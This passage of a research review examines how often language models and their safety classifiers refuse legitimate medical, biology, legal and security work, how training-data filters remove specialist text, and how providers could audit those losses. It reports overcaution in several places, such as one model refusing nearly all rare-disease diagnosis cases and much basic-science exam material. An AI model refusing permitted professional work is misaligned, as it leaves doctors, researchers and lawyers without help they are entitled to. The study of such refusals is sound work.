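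Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused no more than 0.4% of the questions in any of these sets. Most of the marks Fable 5 lost on MedQA came from refusals, so its lower overall scores don't show that it has less medical knowledge than its predecessor. The comparison in the fourth column somewhat favours Fable 5, because the other models' scores include questions that it refused.

Most of the MedQA questions that Fable 5 refused were about basic science. Questions from the first stage of the US medical licensing exam, which covers subjects such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the questions it refused but 45.1% of those it answered.

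RareBench's questions, by contrast, contain ordinary lists of symptoms, and Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122. The prompt had told the model to act as a clinical decision support system. To check whether this wording caused the refusals, the researchers retried the refused questions with a plainer prompt, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011.

The type of disease seemed to matter more. Fable 5 refused 99.7% of cases from a collection in which inherited metabolic disorders of childhood, such as phenylketonuria, were common. It refused 48.8% of cases from another collection, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Nobody has explained this difference. Okonkwo and colleagues say these rates came from the original prompt, but the rates for all the collections imply a total of 1,011 refusals, so they evidently came from the plainer prompt.

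Most other recent models rarely refuse medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four on open-ended questions in nine languages, with 400 answers per language. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. *HealMed* counted an answer as a refusal only if it gave no useful information, so these figures exclude vague or incomplete answers.

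*HealthBench-Psych* (2026) tested 20 models on 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any. Opus 5 refused ten (1.6%), many of them about psychiatric drugs or from clinicians asking about a patient's care. Fable 5 refused three (0.5%), all related to diseases such as Alzheimer's. These rates are low for a chatbot that members of the public use occasionally, but a psychiatrist who asks about medication all day might be refused more often, because the refusals were concentrated in such questions.

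Models that control equipment may refuse more. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* tested 72 models on harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. They refused 11.9% on average, although 44 refused fewer than 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models. How often a model refused harmless instructions did not correlate significantly with how often it carried out harmful ones. Some models therefore did little of either, and a developer can make a model safe without making it refuse many harmless requests.

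### Biological research

Researchers disagree more about which requests a model should answer when the subject is laboratory biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three requests to design or analyse proteins. The requests in each set involve much the same work on different proteins. In one set, the model has to design a protein that binds tightly to a human protein in the harmless version, a tuberculosis protein in the borderline version and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version.

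The researchers tested 19 models in May 2026, asking each question five times. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. To measure how well a model distinguished between the versions, they used Youden's J:

*J* = *d* − *b*

Here *d* is the share of dual-use requests that the model refuses, and *b* is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. *J* is 0 for a model that refuses everything or nothing, and 1 for a perfect model.

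xAI's Grok 4.20 scored highest, at 0.787, but ranked only seventh for overall refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting dual-use requests, so it was presumably refusing more of the other requests.

Even a high *J* doesn't show that a model refuses the right requests, because Weidener and colleagues sorted the requests by the organism or toxin involved, regardless of purpose. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of a treatment or diagnostic test, so a researcher working on an antidote might object to some of the refusals that raise a model's score.

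*BioTIER* (2026), a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has separate sets of dangerous and harmless questions. The 52 models tested differed by more than 90 percentage points in the share of dangerous questions they refused, but most answered the large majority of harmless ones. *BioTIER* concludes that a model can refuse more dangerous requests without refusing more legitimate ones.

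A later result supports this. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as containing 398 high-risk and 144 harmless questions. Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk ones, the second-highest rate of 13 models, and was only slightly more likely than the others to refuse the harmless ones.

The results are worse when models carry out longer research tasks with software tools. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and supporting software, and found that they refused routine work at significant rates and also missed many concealed threats. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology, so a model might refuse a harmless task because of a suspicious keyword but miss a danger hidden in a protein file. When a researcher uses a model to run several steps in sequence, a single refusal can stop the whole process.

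### Legal work and evidence of crime

There is very little evidence about refusals of legal requests. None of the tests described so far involves working with evidence of violent or sexual crime. A criminal lawyer might need a timeline of an assault from several witness statements, a comparison of two accounts of a rape, or a summary of messages in a child-grooming case. There seems to be no published refusal rate for tasks like these.

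The closest figures come from Anthropic's child-safety tests, which include harmless questions on the subject in seven languages. Fable 5.1 refused none of them without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation. It refused 0.17% with the system prompt used in Anthropic's own app. Sonnet 5 refused 0.63% without a system prompt and 1.35% with the app's. These results are reassuring about general questions, but a lawyer would more often upload documents that describe the abuse itself.

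The same tests show how legal needs could conflict with safety training. In some longer conversations, Fable 5.1 accepted that a user had an academic or protective purpose and gave specific details of grooming tactics. Anthropic treated this as a weakness, although it noted that the details were available in published child-protection material. A prosecutor explaining to a jury how an adult gained a child's trust could need those details.

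The classifiers that cause Fable models to fall back don't cover violence or sexual crime, so witness statements alone shouldn't trigger them. A case file could still trigger them if it contains a toxicology report or a malware analysis.

A useful test would give a model realistic case documents, ask for ordinary legal work, and check whether the answers were complete. A model might summarise a victim's statement but leave out the act that determines which crime the defendant committed. A count of refusals would record that as a success, and the lawyer might not notice the omission without reading the original.

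### Telling the possible causes apart

A model might refuse a legitimate request because a filter changed its training data, because its developer trained it to refuse similar requests, or because a separate classifier blocked the answer. Each explanation calls for a different comparison:

| Possible cause | Comparison that would isolate it |
|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered their data |
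| Training to refuse | Two copies of one model, with and without that training |
| Classifier | The same model with the classifier on and off |

Researchers would have to keep everything else the same, including the system prompt. In Anthropic's general safety tests, Fable 5.1 refused no harmless questions without a system prompt and 0.34% of them with the instructions from its app. The increase is small, but the instructions alone caused it.

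Checking whether the model has the knowledge to answer would also help. A model that lacks the knowledge usually gives a wrong answer instead of refusing, as Rathi and Radford found when they removed medicine from their training data. If a model refuses a question but correctly answers a reworded version, missing knowledge can't explain the refusal.

In one case from the student competition, a student training for a try-out asked Llama 3.3 for a program that would try default passwords on every web application on a network, and the model refused. When Campbell and colleagues removed the reference to the try-out, it gave a complete answer. The model therefore had the knowledge, which suggests that its refusal training caused the refusal, although one example can't show how common this is.

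The classifier is almost certainly the main cause of Fable 5's refusals in biology and medicine. The interface Okonkwo and colleagues used to access the model marked the refusals as blocks. On MedXpertQA, the model returned no text for 266 of the 305 refused questions, and for the other 39 it had produced substantial clinical reasoning before the block.

Because Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would answer blocked requests, and the interface never reported that it had, Okonkwo and colleagues didn't attribute the refusals to the classifier. But according to Anthropic's help page, developers who use this interface have to set up the fallback themselves, which would explain why it never reported one. The researchers also considered the refused questions too ordinary for a classifier aimed at dangerous biology, but Anthropic later confirmed that it had blocked almost all biology at launch.

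There is also good evidence that Fable 5 had the relevant knowledge. The other three models in the study all correctly answered 215 of the 258 MedQA questions that it refused or got wrong, so most of these were not especially hard. Each PubMedQA question came with a summary of a research paper and asked for an answer based only on that summary, yet Fable 5 refused a fifth of them. When the plainer prompt led it to answer 104 RareBench cases, its first diagnosis was correct in 39.4% of them. Those cases may have been easier than the rest, but the model could evidently do the task.

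In the anonymous test, Fable 5 blocked every question on school biology but only 11 of 15 on virology. This pattern also doesn't match what a weapons filter would remove, since such a filter would damage virology most and school biology much less.

The most direct test would be to ask Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the same legitimate questions, because they are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic has published such a comparison for cyberattacks, in which the classifiers prevented Fable 5 from making any progress, but not for medical questions or defensive security work. Its safety tests come close, because they ran without the production classifiers. In those tests, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests with no system prompt. But the requests covered subjects in Anthropic's usage policy, not medical exams, so the gap between 0.01% and the 17.4% on MedQA can't be attributed to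 the classifier alone.

Such comparisons are harder for outsiders, who usually can't switch a classifier off. Weidener and colleagues found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for others, and they suspect the cause is how users reach the models rather than the models themselves. They point out that changing the system prompt altered the refusal rates of two Anthropic models by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 26.7 to 86.7 points for three models from other companies. Either a separate classifier or refusal training that was hard to override could explain that stability.

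Researchers can record a model's own refusals separately from a classifier's blocks when the provider marks which is which. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) does this, on the grounds that no change in the conversation can lift a classifier's block. It also reports that current models answer nearly everything in the older tests of over-refusal. A hospital could therefore choose a model that scores very well on those tests and still find that a classifier blocks its questions.

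Researchers have made only limited comparisons of this kind for filtered training data. Reddy and colleagues tested a refusal-based filter on fine-tuning data, and it changed refusals of harmless requests only slightly. Rathi and Radford applied a document filter to pretraining data, which indirectly affected refusals by making it harder for a model to learn which requests to refuse. But Rathi and Radford used small models, and neither study used requests from working professionals.

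The teams led by O'Brien and Chen had more suitable pairs of models, trained with and without weapons-related text, but they tested for knowledge rather than refusals. Someone could give both models in such a pair the same refusal training, then ask them questions from doctors, toxicologists and virologists. If the filtered model refused more of the questions, the filter would be the cause.

Without such a pair, the subjects a model refuses are weak evidence of the cause. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, SecureBio based its test on a classification of biological topics that it designed for both refusals and data filtering. A developer who used the same classification for both would remove text on a subject and also train the model to refuse questions about it. A virologist who received a refusal could not tell whether the model also lacked the knowledge.

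## Who loses most, and who can get an exemption

A virologist whose questions a model refuses can sometimes apply for fewer restrictions, but this helps only if the model learned virology, which depends on what its developer removed from the training data. Some fields have lost much more than others, and in several of them nobody has measured the effect.

### What researchers measured in each field

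| Case | Material removed or excluded | Field that lost legitimate text | Test of usefulness in that field | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | Pages containing a listed word | Medicine, law and others | None | Unknown |
| Perspective, tested by Longpre and colleagues | Pages scored as toxic | Not measured by field | Biomedical questions, mostly school science | Scores 0.5% to 3.3% lower |
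| LARF on medical fine-tuning data | The 2,000 highest-scoring of 10,000 answers | Medicine | Yes, no or maybe questions about research | Within 0.5 points of random removal |
| *Deep Ignorance* | Documents with terms linked to biological weapons | Infectious-disease medicine, virology | None reported separately | General score 0.1 to 1.7 points lower |
| Anthropic's CBRN filter | Documents scored as weapons-related | Not reported | Chemistry and biology questions | No significant drop |
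| Rathi and Radford | Medical text, on purpose | Medicine, some biology | Medical exams | Close to guessing |
| ESM3-open | Viral proteins, on purpose | Virology | Effects of mutations in viruses | Correlation down from 0.28 to 0.17 |
| Evo 2 | Viruses of animals, plants and fungi, on purpose | Virology | Effects of mutations in human viruses | No correlation |

The large losses all occurred when developers removed a field from the training data on purpose. In the other cases, there was a small loss, no detectable loss or no test. None of these experiments tested a model on legal work or on defending computer systems, so law firms and security teams can't take reassurance from them. Medicine has had more tests, but a model can pass most of them without being able to advise a doctor.

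### Two ways to measure unequal loss

Researchers who want to know whether a filter hurts one group more than another can compare how much text each group loses, or how much worse the model becomes at each group's tasks:

removal ratio = share of group A's text removed / share of group B's text removed

performance gap = drop in score on A's tasks − drop in score on B's tasks

The removal ratio is much easier to calculate because it doesn't require training a model. In C4, for example, the word list removed pages in African American English at nearly seven times the rate for pages in White-aligned English. Measuring the performance gap requires two models that differ only in the filter, and a good test for each group. ESM3's score on predictions about mutations fell by 0.11 for viral proteins and 0.01 for the rest, a gap of 0.10.

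A high removal ratio doesn't reliably predict a large performance gap, partly because the ratio doesn't measure how much text remains. Suppose a filter removes 20% of 10 million pages on diabetes and 10% of 50 pages on a rare metabolic disorder. Diabetes loses text at twice the rate, but the 8 million remaining pages will contain nearly every fact in the deleted ones. The five lost pages on the rare disorder could include the only one that gives a safe dose for infants.

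Models also learn about one subject from data on other subjects, which helps more with some tasks than others. Removing sequences from ESM3-open's training data reduced its ability to predict the effects of viral mutations far more than its ability to predict the shapes of viral proteins. The quality of the deleted text also matters, which is why a filter that gave biomedical articles low quality scores could still improve biomedical results in tests by Longpre and colleagues.

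### People named in the deleted text

Stranisci and Hardmeier measured removal rates for people mentioned on web pages. They took five samples of about 103,000 English pages from an August 2024 crawl and matched names to Wikidata, a public database. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions of people they could identify. They grouped these people by gender, and classed them as Western or post-colonial based on country of birth and membership of minorities such as African Americans.

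They then applied two word lists, three toxicity classifiers and two quality filters. The quality filters kept pages that resembled either Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The table shows the percentage of mentions that each filter removed:

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
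| Shutterstock word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Hatebase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7 | 15.1 | 11.2 | 17.2 |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 33.1 | 44.6 | 33.4 | 42.6 |

Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that the word lists and toxicity classifiers always affect women most. The results for the Shutterstock list, FastText and profanity-check clearly support this. The Hatebase results don't fully support it, because Hatebase removed post-colonial men slightly more often than Western women. Perspective flagged only 459 sentences, too few for the tiny differences between groups to mean much.

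The quality filters reversed the pattern and removed text about men more often. They also did little to remove harmful text. The Wikipedia version kept about 90% of the sentences that the other filters had flagged as harmful, compared with 85% of all sentences.

Removal ratios can be misleading. The Shutterstock list removed mentions of Western women at 1.8 times the rate of Western men, but it removed so little text overall that Western women's share of all mentions fell only from 17.3% to 17.0%. The OpenWebText filter deleted a third of all mentions of women, yet women's share of mentions rose from 21.5% to 24.7% because the filter deleted an even larger fraction of mentions of men. Whether that filter put women at a disadvantage depends on whether a model needs more text about them or a larger share of the total.

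Some of the gap with word lists and classifiers comes from removals those filters were meant to make. The occupation they removed most often among Western women was pornographic actor, which wasn't among the five most common before filtering. Among post-colonial women, models were also removed far out of proportion to their numbers. Among men, the occupations removed most often were much the same as the most common ones.

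Other matches look like mistakes. "Dick" was among the most frequent matches on the Shutterstock list and is also a man's first name. The Hatebase list's most frequent matches included "married to", which is common in biographies and family-law judgments.

The study counted people others had written about, nearly all of them well known enough to have a Wikipedia page. It can't show how much text by women the filters removed, or whether a model trained on the remaining text would serve women worse.

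Outsiders may find such comparisons harder to make for newer models. In their survey of 55 technical reports, Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers of early models such as BERT largely ignored harmful text. Developers then became more open, encouraged by a well-known 2021 critique of large language models, and some published both their filters and the results. More recent reports tend to be vague. For example, the report for Google's Gemma models mentions rules and classifiers but doesn't specify them. This trend is the researchers' interpretation. They didn't count reports by year, and they name exceptions such as Dolma.

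### Occupations and regions that lose web pages

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examines how data filters affect different website creators. The researchers collected "About" pages from 10.3 million sites, extracted the creators' occupations and locations, and ran ten filters on another page from each site. These filters select for quality or English, not safety, so the study shows how unevenly ordinary data cleaning affects creators before a developer adds any safety filter.

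One set of rules, first used for DeepMind's Gopher model, removes pages that are too short or repetitive, contain too many symbols, or lack common English words. It removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages, but 16% of counsellors' and 17% of psychotherapists'. Of the 50 subjects, law had the lowest removal rate, at 19%, while fashion lost 47%.

Lucy and colleagues also rebuilt the quality classifier used for GPT-3. When they removed the lowest-scoring 10% of all pages, home inspectors lost 33% of theirs and estate agents lost 24%. A similar classifier trained only on Wikipedia removed 20% of dental assistants' pages. All five model-based quality filters gave slightly lower scores to pages by people in less prestigious occupations.

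Law's good result is consistent with the problems toxicity classifiers have with court judgments, because lawyers' websites mostly describe their services in formal prose, while judgments may quote slurs and describe assaults. A developer who applied both kinds of filter could keep law firms' marketing but remove court judgments.

A sole practitioner's website is not especially likely to be removed, at least at this stage. The Gopher rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations', and most of the other filters also removed a smaller share of individuals' pages.

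Location had a more consistent effect, and pages from Asia fared worst. The Gopher rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe. CLD2, a language detector used for the Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia. This is partly because many East Asian sites in the sample sold equipment, and product lists score badly everywhere. But Asian pages still scored lowest on all four language detectors after the researchers controlled for subject and length.

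Lucy and colleagues found two explanations. The detectors classified names of people, places and products as foreign words, and they penalised pages that contain more than one language. A clinic in Taipei that publishes its advice in Chinese and English could lose both versions from an English dataset. The study probably understates such losses, because its pages had all passed a lenient test for English beforehand.

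Like Stranisci and Hardmeier, Lucy and colleagues did not train any models, so they measured who loses text but not who gets worse answers. They also point out that some authors may welcome removal because they don't want AI companies to use their work.

### Exemptions for security work

Users can't put deleted pages back, but they can sometimes persuade a provider to relax a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), published on October 6, acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. The expanded programme relaxes these blocks for approved users in three tiers, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out:

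| Tier | Who can apply | Examples of permitted work | Users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | None |

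Individuals need a paid plan and government photo identification, and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations give their registration details and confirm that they use certain security controls, which for Red Team Access include background checks and company-controlled devices. A testing firm must also provide a credential in its own name, such as a recognised accreditation or credit for a recently discovered vulnerability. A smaller firm without one can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year and has two certified testers, public information about its services and evidence of recent work. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for the highest tier.

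Approval covers an organisation's own systems. To work for clients, an organisation must submit a second application for each service, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly. According to an earlier version of the page, Anthropic also considers the legal environment where an applicant operates and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Approved users may still have permitted work refused or blocked.

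OpenAI has similar arrangements. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in April 2026 the company was expanding its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. It also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model fine-tuned to refuse legitimate security work less often. Participants included large companies such as US Bank and Zscaler, and OpenAI gave access to the American and British government bodies that evaluate AI. Through OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access*, businesses and security practitioners can apply for its most capable models by giving extra identification and describing their professional use. Trusted users still may not create malware or test systems without authorisation. OpenAI also set aside $10 million in credits for teams that find and fix vulnerabilities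 in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

Defenders can get some help without using a restricted model themselves. Anthropic (2026) offered open-source projects free, regular security scans by its strongest models when it launched its Cyber Mission on October 8. This suits volunteers who maintain widely used software but have no security team.

### Exemptions for biology

Biology programmes are newer and depend more on institutions. Approval under Anthropic's cyber programme does not relax its biology safeguards. In late August 2026, Anthropic said that biologists and chemists would remain limited to its Opus models for now, and that it had enrolled the first participants in a separate scheme developed with the US government. It has since introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive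 biology safeguards.

The August announcement also offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. To qualify, a lab's principal investigator must work at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Any researcher could apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. A separate scheme for rare disease research offered possible exemptions to projects that might trigger the biology classifiers. Anthropic cited a small nonprofit as an example of an existing user in that field.

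OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, and concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The terms of its biology access programme allow clinical work, public-health work, and drug and vaccine development, but an institution must have authorised the research.

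### Permission without knowledge

All these programmes let a model use knowledge it already has, by relaxing a classifier or, for GPT-5.4-Cyber, by training the model to refuse less. If a developer removed most papers on viral hepatitis before pretraining, relaxing a classifier would let the model answer questions about the disease, but the answers would be poor.

An exemption would probably give biologists most of what they lack with Claude. Fable 5 did very well on the medical questions it answered, and Jerry Wei has said that Anthropic decided against filtering training data as its approach to biological and chemical weapons. Anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models and remove their refusals, but OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and an exemption can't restore it.

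Restoring knowledge takes more work. As O'Brien suggests, a provider could train a second model on the removed text and offer it to registered specialists. Users can also put the missing documents in the prompt, which worked well in *Deep Ignorance* when the prompt included the right abstract. An organisation with enough data could fine-tune the model, though a provider that used a refusal-based filter might delete the most useful examples.

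### Who can work around a loss

No study compares how large and small organisations cope with filtered or restricted models. The programmes' rules are good evidence of who may apply, but claims about their practical effects are mostly inference.

Independent security researchers are better off than one might expect, because they can apply for Defense Access with an ordinary paid subscription and should hear back within days. This access covers work such as the malware analysis that models often refused in the student competition. But they can't get permission to develop exploits, even if they do the same work as a large company's testers. A one-person firm could apply for the higher tier if it has been credited with a recent discovery, but it couldn't use the route for smaller firms, which requires two testers.

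In biology, the rules favour large institutions much more clearly. A university hospital is likely to have a biosafety committee, a legal department and perhaps a service agreement with OpenAI. A rural clinic probably has none of these, and a scientist without an employer can't obtain institutional authorisation. The clinic may rarely need an exemption, since Anthropic relaxed its restrictions on everyday clinical questions in August. But it would be at a disadvantage when an occasional poisoning or unusual infection involves toxicology or virology.

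The clinic, like a hospital, could put a treatment guideline into the prompt. This should work well for common conditions with free national guidelines. For rarer conditions, a hospital is more likely than the clinic to have journal subscriptions and someone with time to find the right paper.

Neither a large law firm nor a public defender can apply for an exemption, because none of these programmes is for legal work. If a model won't summarise a witness's account of an assault, the firm can more easily pay someone to set up an open-weight model on its own computers or have a junior lawyer write the summary, but the public defender may have no alternative.

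Independent experts in criminal cases involving computers may also have trouble getting an exemption. Suppose a public defender hires one to examine malware found on a client's laptop. The expert could have Defense Access for personal research, but under Anthropic's rules, work for a client counts as external use, which needs separate approval and a company officer's signature. An expert without a company might not be able to provide that signature. A large forensic firm could complete the process once and use the approval for many cases.

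Speakers of languages other than English probably lose out in several ways. English filters remove bilingual pages, safety classifiers trained on English can misjudge other languages, and one older model refused more medical questions in Swahili and Zulu than it did on average. There is some evidence for each effect, but nobody has measured them together. The access programmes relax safeguards by type of work, which would not help a nurse whose language is scarce in the training data.

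### Whether the loss is a fair price

The case for accepting these losses is that they are small and the harm they might prevent is enormous. Anthropic made this argument for blocking almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. It said the model could give a malicious person abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, and that misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the launch for everyone by weeks or months.

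The same reasoning applies to training filters, and a simple comparison shows its force. A filter is worth its cost if:

*p* × *H* > *n* × *c*

- *p* is the amount by which the filter reduces the yearly probability of a catastrophe.
- *H* is the harm the catastrophe would do.
- *n* is the number of legitimate users who lose something.
- *c* is the average yearly loss to each of them.

Suppose that a filter costs each of a million professionals $100 a year, and that a pandemic would do $10 trillion of damage. The total cost is $100 million a year, so the filter pays for itself if it lowers the yearly probability of a pandemic by at least one in 100,000. A doctor could agree that the filter is worthwhile overall and still be worse off because of it.

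The weak point is *p*, which nobody has measured. Some filters have no plausible effect on it. The C4 word list removed medical and legal pages to keep out sex and profanity, so the risk of a catastrophe can't justify those deletions. Filtering medical fine-tuning data with LARF barely reduced harmful answers in two of the three main models tested. Filtering biology out of pretraining data is easier to justify, especially for an open-weight model, which its developer can't recall, but O'Brien himself now thinks *Deep Ignorance* made the benefit look too large.

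The cost could also be much higher than $100 if a filter delays a treatment. Anthropic points out that developing a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that research on snake venom led to captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure. A filter that slowed vaccine research could make a pandemic worse, which would reduce the benefit meant to justify the filter.

Even when a filter's total benefits exceed the losses it causes, an average loss of $100 may include much larger losses for a few people. Exemptions reduce those losses at modest cost to the provider, so the argument for filtering is most persuasive when the affected users can get an exemption. It is weaker for scientists without an institution and for anyone using a model that never learned the material.

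## How a provider could audit what its filter discards

To find out how much legitimate specialist text a filter removes, a provider has to examine some of the text it removed. Developers more often check for harmful material that the filter missed. *MONET* (2026) describes an image dataset whose developers removed any picture that at least one of several detectors flagged as unsafe. They accepted some false positives in order to miss fewer harmful images. They then inspected the 100 closest matches to a small set of known unsafe images and found nothing harmful that the filters had missed. They describe no similar check of the 1.19 million images that the detectors had removed.

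Checking the flagged material can give a much less reassuring result. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, report a check of 975 documents that a safety classifier had predicted to be severely harmful. It confirmed 2.7% of them as severe and found 61% benign, including source code and safety data sheets, which explain how to handle dangerous chemicals. A hospital or law firm would also want to know how many of the benign documents came from its own field. An audit could answer that in seven steps:

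1. Keep a record of everything the filter removes.
2. Label it by field.
3. Draw a separate random sample from each field.
4. Have specialists judge the samples against a written standard.
5. Estimate the number of errors, with margins.
6. Compare models trained with and without the removed text.
7. Change the filter and repeat the audit.

### Recording and labelling what the filter removes

For each removed document, the provider should record the version of the filter, the document's score and any blocklisted words it contained. The record doesn't need a second copy of the text if the provider still has the original web crawl. For a filter that removes individual tokens, the record should also include the surrounding passage, because nobody can judge a few deleted words out of context.

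A provider should label documents by field before filtering, so that it can count the medical documents it kept as well as those it removed. Reflection, which developed the open-weight model Beam, did something similar with quality filters. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, it sorted its web pages into maths, code, other science and technology, general English, and other languages, then filtered each group differently. A widely used set of quality rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the text in each of the three technical collections that Reflection eventually used, or about 1.8 trillion tokens.

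Those rules were not safety filters, but the result shows that a developer can measure removals by field even when it starts with 97 billion documents. A safety audit would need narrower groups than Reflection's, none of which separates medicine or law from everything else. Some documents belong to two fields, such as a court judgment that quotes a toxicology report. The provider could sample each under its main field and note the other.

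### Judging the samples

The provider should write down what counts as legitimate before anyone reads the samples. For a filter aimed at weapons, a document might count as legitimate if professionals would use it in ordinary work and it adds little to what a would-be attacker could already learn from a textbook. The standard should include worked cases, such as an article on combination antibiotics, because reviewers will otherwise decide dual-use questions differently from one another.

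Doctors and pharmacists would judge the medical sample, security analysts the security sample and lawyers the legal one. Two people should judge each document independently, without seeing its score. Mixing in some documents that the filter kept would help stop reviewers from assuming that everything they see was removed for a good reason.

A language model could judge many more documents, but the provider would have to check its judgments against the specialists'. Reflection built a language-model judge of text quality that agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.82) with a small set of hand-picked examples, including deliberately difficult cases such as well-written documents on taboo subjects. On the same set, two popular quality classifiers ranked a good document above a bad one only 65% and 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An off-the-shelf classifier could be just as bad at recognising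 legitimate toxicology.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a filter has discarded 10 million documents, and specialists judge 400 from each of four groups:

| Field | Discarded | Judged legitimate | Margin | Estimated wrongful removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 1.5 million | 60% | ±4.8 points | 900,000 |
| Security | 0.5 million | 50% | ±4.9 points | 250,000 |
| Law | 1 million | 75% | ±4.2 points | 750,000 |
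| Other | 7 million | 10% | ±2.9 points | 700,000 |
| All | 10 million | 26% | ±2.2 points | 2,600,000 |

The margins for the four fields come from the usual formula for 95% confidence:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the share that the specialists judged legitimate and *n* is the number of documents they read. For medicine, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400), or 4.8 percentage points. The filter therefore wrongly removed between about 830,000 and 970,000 medical documents.

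The three professional fields make up 30% of the discarded documents but 73% of the wrongful removals. Reporting only the overall wrongful removal rate of 26% would hide this difference.

Sampling each field separately matters most for security, the smallest field. A single random sample of 400 from the whole discarded set would contain only about 20 security documents, leaving a margin of about 22 points. With an estimate of 50%, the true share could be anywhere from 28% to 72%, a range almost useless for deciding whether to change the filter. Even a single sample of 1,600, the combined size of the four separate samples, would contain only about 80 security documents and leave a margin of 11 points.

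These percentages are shares of the discarded text. A false-positive rate also depends on how many legitimate documents the filter kept. If it kept 20 million legitimate medical documents, there were originally 20.9 million, and the filter removed 0.9 million of them:

0.9 / 20.9 = 4.3%

Most of the medical documents the filter discarded were legitimate, but it kept more than 95% of the legitimate medical documents in the corpus. That percentage depends on the estimate of 20 million legitimate medical documents, which the provider would have to check by sampling the text the filter kept. If the true number were 10 million, the false-positive rate would be 8.3%.

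The reading would not take very long. If two specialists each spent five minutes on every document, they would need a combined 270 hours or so for all 1,600.

### Comparing models trained with and without the removed text

To measure how much worse filtering made the model at professional work, the provider needs two models that differ only in whether they were trained on the removed text.

Minder and colleagues trained such a pair. Both models processed the same batches in the same order, including the flagged documents, but in one model they switched off learning on those documents. This rules out differences caused by replacement text. They then gave both models identical post-training, so any difference in what the finished models refuse would come from the filtering or from chance. The drawback is that the filtered model learned from 5.5% less text. A provider could control for this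 by training a third model with learning switched off on the same amount of randomly chosen text.

The provider then needs to run three kinds of test together:

- **Open-ended expert tasks**, such as planning a patient's treatment. Specialists should write the marking guide.
- **Over-refusal tests** made up of legitimate requests from the same field.
- **Harmful-capability tests**, which measure whether the filter has reduced the knowledge or skills that it was meant to reduce.

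A low score on expert tasks could mislead on its own, because the model might have refused some of them, so the provider should record refusals separately from wrong answers. Reflection did this with World-Class Biology, a set of 96 open-ended research questions marked against guides written by experts. Beam refused 4.9% of the questions. It got 37.9% right overall, and 39.8% of the ones it answered.

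The combination of results suggests what the provider should do next:

| Expert tasks | Legitimate requests refused | Harmful capability | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Lower | The filter works with little measurable cost |
| Worse | Unchanged | Lower | Professionals and attackers need some of the same knowledge |
| Worse | Unchanged | Unchanged | The filter removes useful text for no measurable benefit |
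| Unchanged | More | Unchanged | The model has the knowledge but has become more cautious |

Some tests measure professional skill and dangerous capability at once. The Virology Capabilities Test covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting that could be used for good or harm, and it excludes explicitly hazardous material. Beam scored 52% on the text-only questions, compared with 21.1% for human experts. If filtering lowered that score, a biosecurity team could see the drop as a success, while a vaccine laboratory could see it as a loss. The provider therefore also needs to test the model on expert tasks with little relevance to weapons, such as interpreting a patient's test results.

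### Changing the filter and repeating the audit

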